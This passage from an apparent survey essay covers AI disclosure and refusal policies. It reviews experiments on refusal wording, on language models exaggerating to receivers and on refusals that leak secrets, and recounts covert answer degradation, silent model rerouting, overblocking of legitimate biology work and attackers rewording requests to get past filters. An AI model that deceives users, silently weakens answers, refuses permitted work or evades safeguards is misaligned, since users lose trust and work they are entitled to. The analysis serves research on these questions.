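None of those experiments involved a refusal. Zheng and colleagues studied refusals using 20 of their paired requests. Each of 480 participants in the United States read eight requests. Half had a harmless motive, which participants were asked to adopt, and half had a harmful one. After each request, participants rated a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance, for a total of 3,840 sets of ratings. They used seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and how frustrating the reply was.

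Participants rated full answers highest and flat refusals lowest, whatever motive they had been given. Partial compliance, a deliberately vague reply with no sign of refusal, lowered ratings on every positive measure less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with a reason and offers of a safer topic rated between partial compliance and flat refusal. Refusals with a reason did slightly better than offers of a safer topic, mainly because they seemed more transparent.

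The assigned motive had a negligible effect on ratings overall, which depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations. But participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than those playing benign ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that detecting intent still has considerable value, which is in some tension with their summary's advice to concentrate on wording instead.

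The study is relevant to the assumption that a message matters only through the information it conveys, because people rate a flat refusal and a refusal with a reason differently even though both withhold the same answer. Similar effects occur outside AI. Dütting and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played the same game differently when its name changed from the "Community Game" to the "Stock Market Game".

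However, these participants only rated replies and had nothing to gain or lose from acting on them. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that people stayed in role, and someone pretending to want to hurt others is a poor substitute for someone who does. The high ratings for partial compliance are also hard to interpret. Readers may rate a vague reply highly because they don't recognise it as a refusal, and they might rate it lower if they knew the developer's policy.

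Developers' training methods may discourage partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues scored the same replies with six reward models, which are programs that grade answers during training, and these often rated partial compliance lowest of all the forms of refusal. Several ranked flat refusals first when the user's motive was malicious.

### Language models as uncommitted senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026) turned Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk into a test for language models. The sender sees a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then guesses the number. The receiver wants the guess to equal $\omega$, and the sender wants it to equal $\omega+b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias.

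The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because a receiver who believed the report would tempt it to add $b$. In equilibrium it reveals only which of several intervals contains the number, and the receiver guesses the middle of that interval. At each boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring guesses. This makes every interval longer than the one below it by $4b$, and the largest possible number of intervals is the largest $N$ for which

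$$2bN(N-1)<1.$$

For a bias of 0.12, the two intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the guesses are 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 would like a guess of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of those guesses.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B play the sender and write 12,000 messages in total. They scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the number itself, to within a twentieth).

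| Sender's bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.2 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. They did reveal less as the bias grew, which the theory predicts. People in similar experiments also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a study by Cai and Wang as an example.

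The models' messages were not truthful, although the paper's title calls the models truthful. The models reported about $\omega+b$. A sophisticated receiver, who knows the bias, can subtract it and recover the number almost exactly, so the messages score highly for information but are a poor strategy against this receiver. They are a perfect strategy against a naive receiver, who takes the report at face value and guesses $\omega+b$, exactly as the sender wants.

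It is unclear whether the models were being strategic. Telling them to maximise their payoff, instead of asking for honesty, made almost no difference. On a 15-question test of whether they understood the game, Claude got all 15 right, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 10 and Llama only one. Leaving Llama out barely changed the results. All four models are well behind current ones, which may behave differently.

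Exaggeration of this kind destroys more information when a scale has a maximum or only a few levels. A model that added 12 percentage points to its true confidence would state 100% for everything above 88%, and users could not tell those answers apart. If it could only say "confident" or hedge, the same bias would make it label as "confident" some wrong answers it would otherwise have hedged. This may help explain why the model in Arghal and colleagues' delegation game, described earlier, harmed users so much more by overstating its chances.

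### Language models persuading other models

Cheng and You's persuasion experiment measured how far senders' arguments for 475 claims shifted the stance of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a seven-point scale. This receiver had no disclosure policy to reason about. The strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, shifted its stance by an average of 0.23 points after one message and 1.27 after three rounds. Training a sender with three billion parameters increased the shift it produced over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

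They also recruited 45 people to judge whether the receiving model had changed its stance in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount in 149 of the conversations. The judgments statistically supported both. Nobody tried to persuade these people, so the check provides little evidence about how persuasive the messages would be to humans.

The averaging rule gives a stricter check. If a receiver starts with accurate beliefs and updates by Bayes' rule, its estimates after the messages must average to its starting estimate. If it also always picks the point on the scale closest to its estimate, rounding shifts each stance by at most half a point, so no sender could move it by more than one point on average. DeepSeek-R1's 1.27 exceeds this limit, as does the 1.48 it achieved with a single message when Mistral-7B was the receiver. These receivers either started with beliefs that were too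 low or gave too little weight to the sender's motives.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as both sender and receiver. They communicate in ordinary prose, for example through a recommendation letter. Including the sender's disclosure policy in the receiver's instructions takes the place of commitment. The experiments reproduced the theory's results in its standard examples.

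*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed that arrangement and had the sender describe its own policy during the conversation. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he is lying about it. When GPT-5 did this with explicit calculations, the receiving models accepted its proposal 98% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary persuasion. When both sides had to infer the underlying probabilities and payoffs, the figures were 93% and 83%.

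A statement like this does not bind the sender, so a rational receiver who cannot check it would ignore it. The high acceptance rates suggest that the model receivers relied on the announced odds anyway, so a developer should not treat these rates as evidence that human users would do the same.

### How well models follow and know their own policy

Even a sincere developer can't announce an accurate refusal policy if its model refuses inconsistently. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent them each request in a new conversation. The requests ranged from safe to clearly harmful, and each came in three wordings. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

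| Model | All requests | Requests it usually answered but sometimes refused | Requests it usually refused but sometimes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover requests that a model refused in 20–40% or 60–80% of cases. With three wordings, this generally means one or two refusals. A model that always predicted its more common response to each request would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than that on requests it usually answered, and Llama did worse. The Claude models did somewhat better, so they could partly predict which wording would change the outcome.

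GPT-5.2 treated 75 of the 300 requests inconsistently, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models. The paper reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and infers that models are rarely close to the borderline between answering and refusing. But three wordings can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design rules out almost all results between 40% and 60%.

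When Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted whether it would refuse a request, its confidence was usually a good guide to its accuracy. It gave the highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Llama's predictions at the same rating were right only 76.3% of the time, mostly because it predicted that it would refuse requests that it then answered. A developer could use Claude's predictions to tell users in advance what it will decline, but Llama's would turn away some people whose requests it would have answered.

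In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied rewording on a larger scale. They collected about 10,000 prompts in groups of similar wordings. The prompts resemble harmful requests but are meant to be harmless. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

Anonto and colleagues then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of prompts, but by this comparison 40.88% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent and only 0.40% of Qwen's were. They conclude that the number of refusals is a poor indicator of how consistent they are.

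That conclusion is plausible, but the hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference. A refusal counts as severe if it scores at least 0.75, and the average scores were 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen. This modest difference in averages put two-fifths of Mistral's refusals over the threshold and almost none of Qwen's. The score also rises when the model processes the refused and accepted wordings more differently, so a high score could mean that the two prompts were less alike. That would make the different treatment easier to justify.

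Refusals are less informative when they are inconsistent. Benign users whose requests are refused can't conclude that the topic is off limits, and adversarial users learn that another wording may work.

### Refusals that reveal the secret

A model can also refuse and give away the answer in the same sentence. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested language models that had been given trade documents and told to keep certain details confidential, such as the identity of an exporter. In 895 trials with adversarial requests for those details, across nine model configurations, 52 replies leaked a protected value, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted the value. A reply such as "I can't confirm that the exporter is Acme Ltd" would be a leak of this kind. Three of the nine configurations never leaked.

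Counting refusals would miss more than half of these leaks. In the theory, a refusal that quotes the secret is full disclosure, however the developer labels it. An auditor therefore has to check the content of each refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

In a separate experiment, Lee and Lee tested a remedy: a program that removed the protected fields before the document reached the model. When models were only instructed to keep the fields confidential, they leaked a value in 56 of 219 adversarial trials, 47 of them with one small open-weight model. When the program removed the fields, models leaked no values in 219 trials and still completed 219 of 220 legitimate tasks. But the program could remove only named fields. In a set of harder documents, where protected values appeared in places such as free text, it failed in all seven cases that the test could detect.

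### Where the experiments agree, and what they have not combined

When senders can't commit in advance to a disclosure rule, both people and models reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts, though they reveal less as interests diverge. As receivers, people adjust to information in the right direction but not far enough. Labels can help them choose better AI systems, but they delegate too little even to a system they know is excellent. Models seem to err in the other direction as receivers, updating more than a Bayesian should and accepting unsupported promises. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but this apparent difference between people and models is a reason not to test a disclosure policy only on simulated users.

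None of these experiments tested a complete disclosure policy, covering answers, hedges, warnings and refusals, on real users who included both benign and adversarial people sending the same requests. Cranford and colleagues included attackers but no benign users whom a warning might deter. In the work by Erlei and colleagues, all participants wanted the same thing. Zheng and colleagues included both benign and adversarial motives, but only as roles, and did not tell participants how often the model would refuse.

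Experimenters could test the theory directly by paying some participants to complete a harmless task and others to extract a harmless token that stands in for dangerous information, while giving both groups identical requests. They could announce the probability of each message and compare the theory's best policy with full disclosure and with silence. Letting participants reword their requests and share what they learned would test two further assumptions behind the warning and private-message results.

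## What deployed systems have told their users

AI developers already apply disclosure policies to a real mix of benign and adversarial users, though outside experiments. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both gave some users weaker answers than they had asked for, and didn't always tell them. Such cases can show whether a policy is feasible, how users react to it and what reasons the developer gives, but not how much harm it prevents, because nobody can observe what the flagged users would have done with a full answer.

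### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but has extra safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities from its answers, known as distillation.

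When a classifier fired during use of Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and users saw a notice of the switch. In the same situation, programs using Fable 5 through Anthropic's interface for software developers (the API) received a refusal with a category of reason by default, but their developers could choose to have Opus answer. Anthropic reported in its launch post that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus.

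Anthropic treated a fourth topic, frontier AI development, differently. Requests about building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, for example, triggered a safeguard that would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since removed this passage from the system card, but Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted it at length. Fable 5 itself would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could weaken its answers by altering the user's prompt, adding a pattern to the model's internal activity (a steering vector), or making small trained adjustments to its weights. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

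Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it would weaken some answers, but users couldn't tell which ones. Those who hadn't read the card had no reason to suspect anything.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that danger was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and a technical restriction would also work on people who ignored the terms.

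### What the critics objected to

The software developer Ready (2026) runs a small travel app and had trained two of its AI components. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, he wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about them, he couldn't know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic had given examples of frontier AI development but had not clearly defined its boundary, and ordinary companies increasingly use techniques that were once confined to AI laboratories.

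The same problem would affect outside evaluators. Someone testing how well Fable 5 could build a training system would be unable to tell whether a low score reflected a lack of ability or a restriction. A visible fallback avoids this because the evaluator can record which model did the work. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic published benchmark results for a later version and explained that some tasks had scored zero because a safeguard intervened, and that Opus models had completed others.

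In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thought the visible safeguards would frustrate users but were within Anthropic's rights. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier for AI research as it had for biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help competitors, even for partly commercial reasons, but that it was a serious mistake to hide the refusal.

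Others objected to the restriction itself, so telling users about it would not address their concerns. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their comments. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the policy would hold back work on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

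### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard, and why it stopped

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about biology and cybersecurity, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June.

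In a fuller statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

When a filter notifies users that it has blocked a request, an attacker can reword his request until no notice appears. If the filter misses 5% of wordings, independently each time, he has a 64% chance of getting at least one through in 20 attempts. To reduce this chance to 5%, the developer needs a filter that misses only about 0.26% of wordings, which usually means flagging more borderline requests, many of them benign. With a hidden safeguard, the attacker gets an answer every time and has to work out for himself which answers are good.

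OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, that the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to devise a way past the model's cybersecurity filter. The institute succeeded on 77.8% of forbidden requests when it made up to 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%.

Hiding a safeguard slows probing but doesn't prevent it. Because Anthropic had announced the policy, a competitor could give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same task, run the code from each and compare the results. An organisation building frontier models can easily afford such tests, but a small company like Ready's probably can't. Hiding the safeguard may therefore have confused benign users more than the people it was aimed at.

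The restriction remained after the reversal. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson also cited national security, saying the restriction was meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their AI chips. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, which is consistent with its explanation.

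### The choice in symbols

Leaving aside whether hiding a restriction is dishonest, a developer can compare how much hidden and visible restrictions harm benign users. Let $f$ be the share of benign requests that a safeguard wrongly flags and $c$ the average loss to a user when this happens, with subscripts $h$ for the hidden policy and $v$ for the visible one. The hidden policy flags fewer benign requests, so $f_h<f_v$, but its mistakes do more harm on average, so $c_h>c_v$. A user who sees a notice can turn to another model at once, while a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days acting on it.

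Hidden degradation also affects answers that nobody weakened. Users who know about the policy will check some good answers unnecessarily and discard others. If this doubt loses them $d$ on average for each ordinary answer, the losses per benign request are

$$L_h=f_hc_h+(1-f_h)\,d,\qquad L_v=f_vc_v,$$

and hiding is better for benign users only if

$$d<\frac{f_vc_v-f_hc_h}{1-f_h}.$$

In the following table, a wrong visible flag counts as a loss of 1 to the user, and a wrong hidden flag counts as a loss of 10. The hidden safeguard wrongly flags 0.03% of benign requests. This is roughly the highest rate possible under Anthropic's estimate, because some of the affected traffic was traffic Anthropic meant to restrict. The other numbers are invented.

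| Benign requests flagged under the visible policy | Loss from visible flags | Loss from hidden flags, ignoring doubt | Doubt per ordinary answer at which the policies are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.027 |

In the middle row, hiding looks more than three times better when the calculation leaves out users' doubt. Even small doubts matter because they apply to nearly every answer. If checking an answer is as much trouble as a wrong visible flag, the advantage disappears once users needlessly check one ordinary answer in 143.

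How much should a user doubt? Suppose the safeguard weakens a share $g$ of someone's requests, weakened answers are always bad, and 10% of ordinary answers are bad too. When this user gets a bad answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the safeguard caused it as

$$\frac{g}{g+0.1\,(1-g)}.$$

Anthropic's estimates that 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations are affected imply that the share of traffic affected varies greatly between users. The table assumes that all the affected traffic comes from those organisations.

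| User | Share of requests weakened ($g$) | Chance that a bad answer was a weakened one |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Affected organisation, if these send 1% of all traffic | 3% | 24% |
| Affected organisation, if these send 0.1% of all traffic | 30% | 81% |

An average user who got a bad answer should almost always have blamed the model, but an AI researcher might reasonably have blamed the safeguard. This helps explain why researchers protested so loudly about a policy that affected so little traffic. Ready didn't know which row applied to him.

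The arithmetic doesn't prove that making the restriction visible was better. If the affected organisations sent 1% of all traffic and nobody else felt any doubt, the average loss would reach 0.007 only if those organisations lost 0.7 on every ordinary answer. That is a large loss, so hiding the restriction could still have minimised the total loss in the middle row, even though it harmed a small group. But doubt would probably spread beyond that group, because a user who learns of one hidden restriction may suspect others, or expect the developer to widen this one without saying so.

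Some of the doubt can also outlast the policy. Lambert praised Anthropic for changing course quickly, but wrote on 11 June that the change didn't fully repair the broken trust. Anthropic had told users about the new notice, "You will see this every time it happens." If users believe this, they can conclude that they have the full model whenever they see no notice, and $d$ falls to zero for this kind of restriction. But they can't easily check it, so they have to rely on Anthropic's word.

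### The false positives that followed

Visible flags were already annoying people before Anthropic extended them to AI research. Anthropic's launch post had described the safeguards as deliberately cautious and stricter than ideal. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy". According to the system card, Anthropic prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers over their precision so that it could launch sooner.

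Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while Anthropic built a better classifier. Biology is hard to filter because legitimate work often resembles dangerous work. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril started with toxic components of snake venom.

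The rule given earlier for warnings also applies to a block this broad. If only one biology question in a million came from someone planning an attack, sending all of them to a weaker model would be worthwhile only if stopping that person prevented about a million times as much harm as the switch did to each benign user. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it justified the false positives by the possibility of a catastrophe, but it doesn't publish the probabilities, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

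In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. Anthropic acknowledged that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

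Under the rule for warnings, loosening a safeguard this way can make sense even if the danger hasn't changed, because hostile users presumably send a far smaller share of blood-test questions than of virology questions. The size of the cut also suggests how broad the launch classifier was. If the new classifier flags nothing that the old one allowed, about 85% of the original biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now permits.

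Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the overblocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task. Commercial pressure also played a part. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

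Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September. It told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Fable 5.1 could now look for software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits or test a system by attacking it still went to Opus models.

Anthropic also describes the cybersecurity change as a 60% reduction in false positives, but part of that reduction comes from allowing a kind of work that the company used to restrict, so the classifier itself may have improved by less. In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied the figure only to benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither figure measures the share of benign requests that the safeguards still flag, and a drop in interventions can't show whether attackers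 now succeed more often.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a similar complaint nine months before Fable 5. In September 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed that another model was replying in their conversations with GPT-4o. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reports that Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said the system could send individual messages to a model designed to handle them with more care when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Users couldn't turn this off. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, and that OpenAI had mentioned the routing before.

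OpenAI meant the second model to give a better reply to someone in distress, so this arrangement differs in purpose from hidden degradation. But users who had chosen GPT-4o still didn't know when another model was replying unless they asked.

The next dispute was about cybersecurity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it wrote in the system card that it would route "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that legitimate developers might be affected while the company calibrated its monitors. But a week later, a paying user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that his session had suddenly become slower and felt different. He wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that he had turned on detailed logging and discovered that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering.

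OpenAI then said it planned to add notices throughout Codex, according to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its community forum. By late April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request, Vaughan reported in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026).

In both companies' cases, users could have known about the general policy before they knew about their own request.

| Case | Had the developer announced the policy? | Did users see a notice when it affected them? |
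|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sensitive conversations, September 2025 | Yes, according to OpenAI | No, but they could ask which model was active |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, early February 2026 | Yes, in the system card | No, but detailed logs named the model |
| Codex, cybersecurity, late April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5, biology and cybersecurity, 9 June 2026 | Yes, in the launch post | Yes |
| Fable 5, frontier AI development, 9 June 2026 | Yes, in the system card | No |
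| Fable 5, frontier AI development, after the reversal | Yes | Yes |

Hidden degradation is compatible with the persuasion model as long as the developer announces that it happens, but users wanted more than that. They seem to have treated the choice of model as part of what they were paying for, and in both Codex and Fable 5's AI-research safeguard, the developer eventually told them about each substitution. Codex also left users in less doubt than Fable 5's original safeguard did, because a suspicious user could check the logs or ask ChatGPT to find out what had happened.

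OpenAI's figures show why mistaken rerouting was likely. Its monitor used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to cybersecurity and then a slower model to judge how dangerous it was. In testing, the slower model caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. For responses from the monitored model, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI chose difficult test cases, so these figures don't measure the error rate in everyday use. It said it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, but noted that false alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers.

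Vaughan describes false alarms over work on login systems, code that handles cookies and, in one report, a routine redesign of a user interface. He advises developers to state their defensive purpose at the start of a prompt, though attackers can do the same.

### The notices OpenAI gives now

For its GPT-5.6 models, released in mid-2026, OpenAI replaced automatic rerouting in Codex with a delay. A flagged user sees a message that the request "requires additional safety checks" and may take longer. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises not to switch models silently through this control. The answer appears if the check finds it safe. Otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown."

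An attacker can learn from the first message that something in the request may have set off the system, which helps with probing. OpenAI's rules for whole accounts partly counter this. After an account sends many risky-looking requests, the checks can run on everything it sends to certain models, including questions unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. The message then appears for harmless requests too, so an attacker learns less by rewording a request and watching for the message. A benign user who has triggered these checks by mistake also learns less, and has to wait for every answer from those models.

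OpenAI says that a notice doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. It suggests that users whose content can't be shown narrow the request and focus on defence or prevention, but adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. Attackers can read this advice too, but they have to give up the operational details to follow it.

Companies that use OpenAI's models through the API face blunter measures. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which describes the rules as of November 2026, suspicious activity above a certain threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access and an error labelled "cyber_policy". If the company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's activity can cut off everyone in the company. The restriction ends after seven days, and anyone who thinks it is a mistake can appeal before then.

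### Access programmes

Both developers also try to tell benign users from adversarial ones by asking for proof. OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. It gave the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which could be the first step towards either repairing the code or attacking it. Since OpenAI can't tell the user's intent from the request, it would look at who was asking.

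By August, security professionals were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with safeguards adjusted for their work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and requires separate approval.

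Proving a legitimate purpose has become quite demanding. By November, according to OpenAI's help pages, individual applicants needed an eligible paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for sign-in. The programme excludes people under 18 and isn't available in every region. These requirements may deter an attacker who uses throwaway accounts, but they also apply to every independent researcher who wants fewer refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that some malicious users may still get through, because identity checks can fail and banned users can return under new names.

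Approved users can still have a request blocked, slowed or rerouted, and Daybreak Blue members who use OpenAI's Astra model are still subject to the model's standard safeguards. The programme has also restricted users by mistake. The Hacker News user reported that Codex rerouted him again after he had verified his identity, and OpenAI later apologised for a technical problem that had led it to remove some Daybreak Blue accounts' access.

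Anthropic runs separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In September, in partnership with the US government, it was enrolling the first life scientists to use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Only a set of US organisations could use the model then, though Anthropic said it planned to extend access abroad. A drug researcher outside the US who asked Fable 5.1 about molecular design would still have been sent to an Opus model and shown a notice saying so.

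## Whether a strategic message can be honest

Anthropic announced in a public document that Fable 5 would weaken some answers without telling users, and critics still accused the company of hiding something from them. Whether a developer can deceive people through a policy it has announced depends on what counts as deception and how deception differs from lying and from staying silent.

### Lying, deceiving and withholding

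Lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Deceiving means causing someone to hold a false belief, with or without words. Withholding means keeping back something one knows without asserting anything false.

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives formal versions of these ideas. He assumes that people share an understanding of what messages mean, so that a message $m$ has the accepted meaning "the state is in the set $\Theta_m$". When the true state is $\theta$, the message is

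- a lie if $\theta$ is not in $\Theta_m$;
- true if $\theta$ is in $\Theta_m$;
- the whole truth if $\Theta_m$ contains $\theta$ and nothing else.

A sender who withholds something sends a message that is true but not the whole truth. Sobel says this could be called a "lie of omission", but he counts the message as true.

His definition of lying ignores the speaker's intentions, although many philosophers say a liar must intend to deceive. He cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

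Deception also depends on how the listener interprets the message. Let $\mu(\cdot\mid m)$ be the listener's belief after message $m$. Sobel calls $m$ deceptive in state $\theta$ if there is another message $n$ for which

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m)=p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n)+(1-p)\,\rho,\qquad 0\le p<1,\quad \mu(\theta\mid n)>0,\quad \rho(\theta)=0.$$

The listener's belief after message $m$ is a weighted average of the belief after message $n$ and some belief that gives the true state zero probability. With only two states, this means $n$ would have led the listener to give the true state a higher probability than $m$ did.

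A lie doesn't deceive listeners who correct for it, as when buyers discount a seller's exaggeration by the right amount. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested exaggerated in this way, and a receiver who knew their bias could have subtracted it. A true but incomplete statement can also deceive, by leaving the listener further from the truth than a complete one would.

### The argument that a known policy deceives nobody

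In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows how the sender chooses its messages. In the running example, a user who reads "confident" believes the answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 75% of the answers with that label are right. The user has no false belief about the label's reliability and can always ignore it. Cheng and You therefore write that language models can influence people by revealing information strategically "without resorting to deception".

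The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example seems honest too. He designs the investigation before he knows whether the defendant is guilty, and the law makes him report the full outcome.

When the model in the example labels a wrong answer "confident", it has already identified the answer as wrong. A hedge would have made the user certain of the error, but "confident" leaves the user thinking there is only a 25% chance that the answer is wrong. The message is therefore deceptive by Sobel's definition. The model mislabels 20% of all its answers this way, which is a quarter of the answers it labels "confident".

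Sobel uses an example with the same structure to show that a sender can deceive a receiver whose beliefs are rational, meaning they follow from Bayes' rule and the sender's actual strategy. He notes that if deception meant causing irrational beliefs, it could never happen in equilibrium. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define deception. Defenders of persuasion judge the sender's policy by whether beliefs are right on average, while Sobel judges each message by whether another one would have brought the receiver closer to the truth.

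Under Sobel's definition, no message is deceptive if every message leaves users with the same belief, so a model that never comments on its reliability deceives nobody about it. This is odd because, in the earlier vague-hedge example, benign users gain 0.2 from silence and 0.4 from the label "probably right", yet only the label can be deceptive. Sobel treats harm separately, calling a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision.

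Whether "confident" is also a lie depends on the wording. When the model knows an answer is wrong, "This answer is right" and "I'm 75% sure of this answer" are both lies. But "three-quarters of the answers with this label are right" is true every time. An informed user draws the same conclusion from all three statements, so a carefully worded message can still deceive without being a lie.

### Users who know only part of the policy

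The defence of persuasion assumes that users know the policy, but some will take "confident" to mean "right". The more cautious user from an earlier section loses 9 from relying on a wrong answer. If they knew the policy, they would ignore the label and lose nothing. If they take the label literally, they rely on 80% of answers, and their average payoff is 0.6 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.2.

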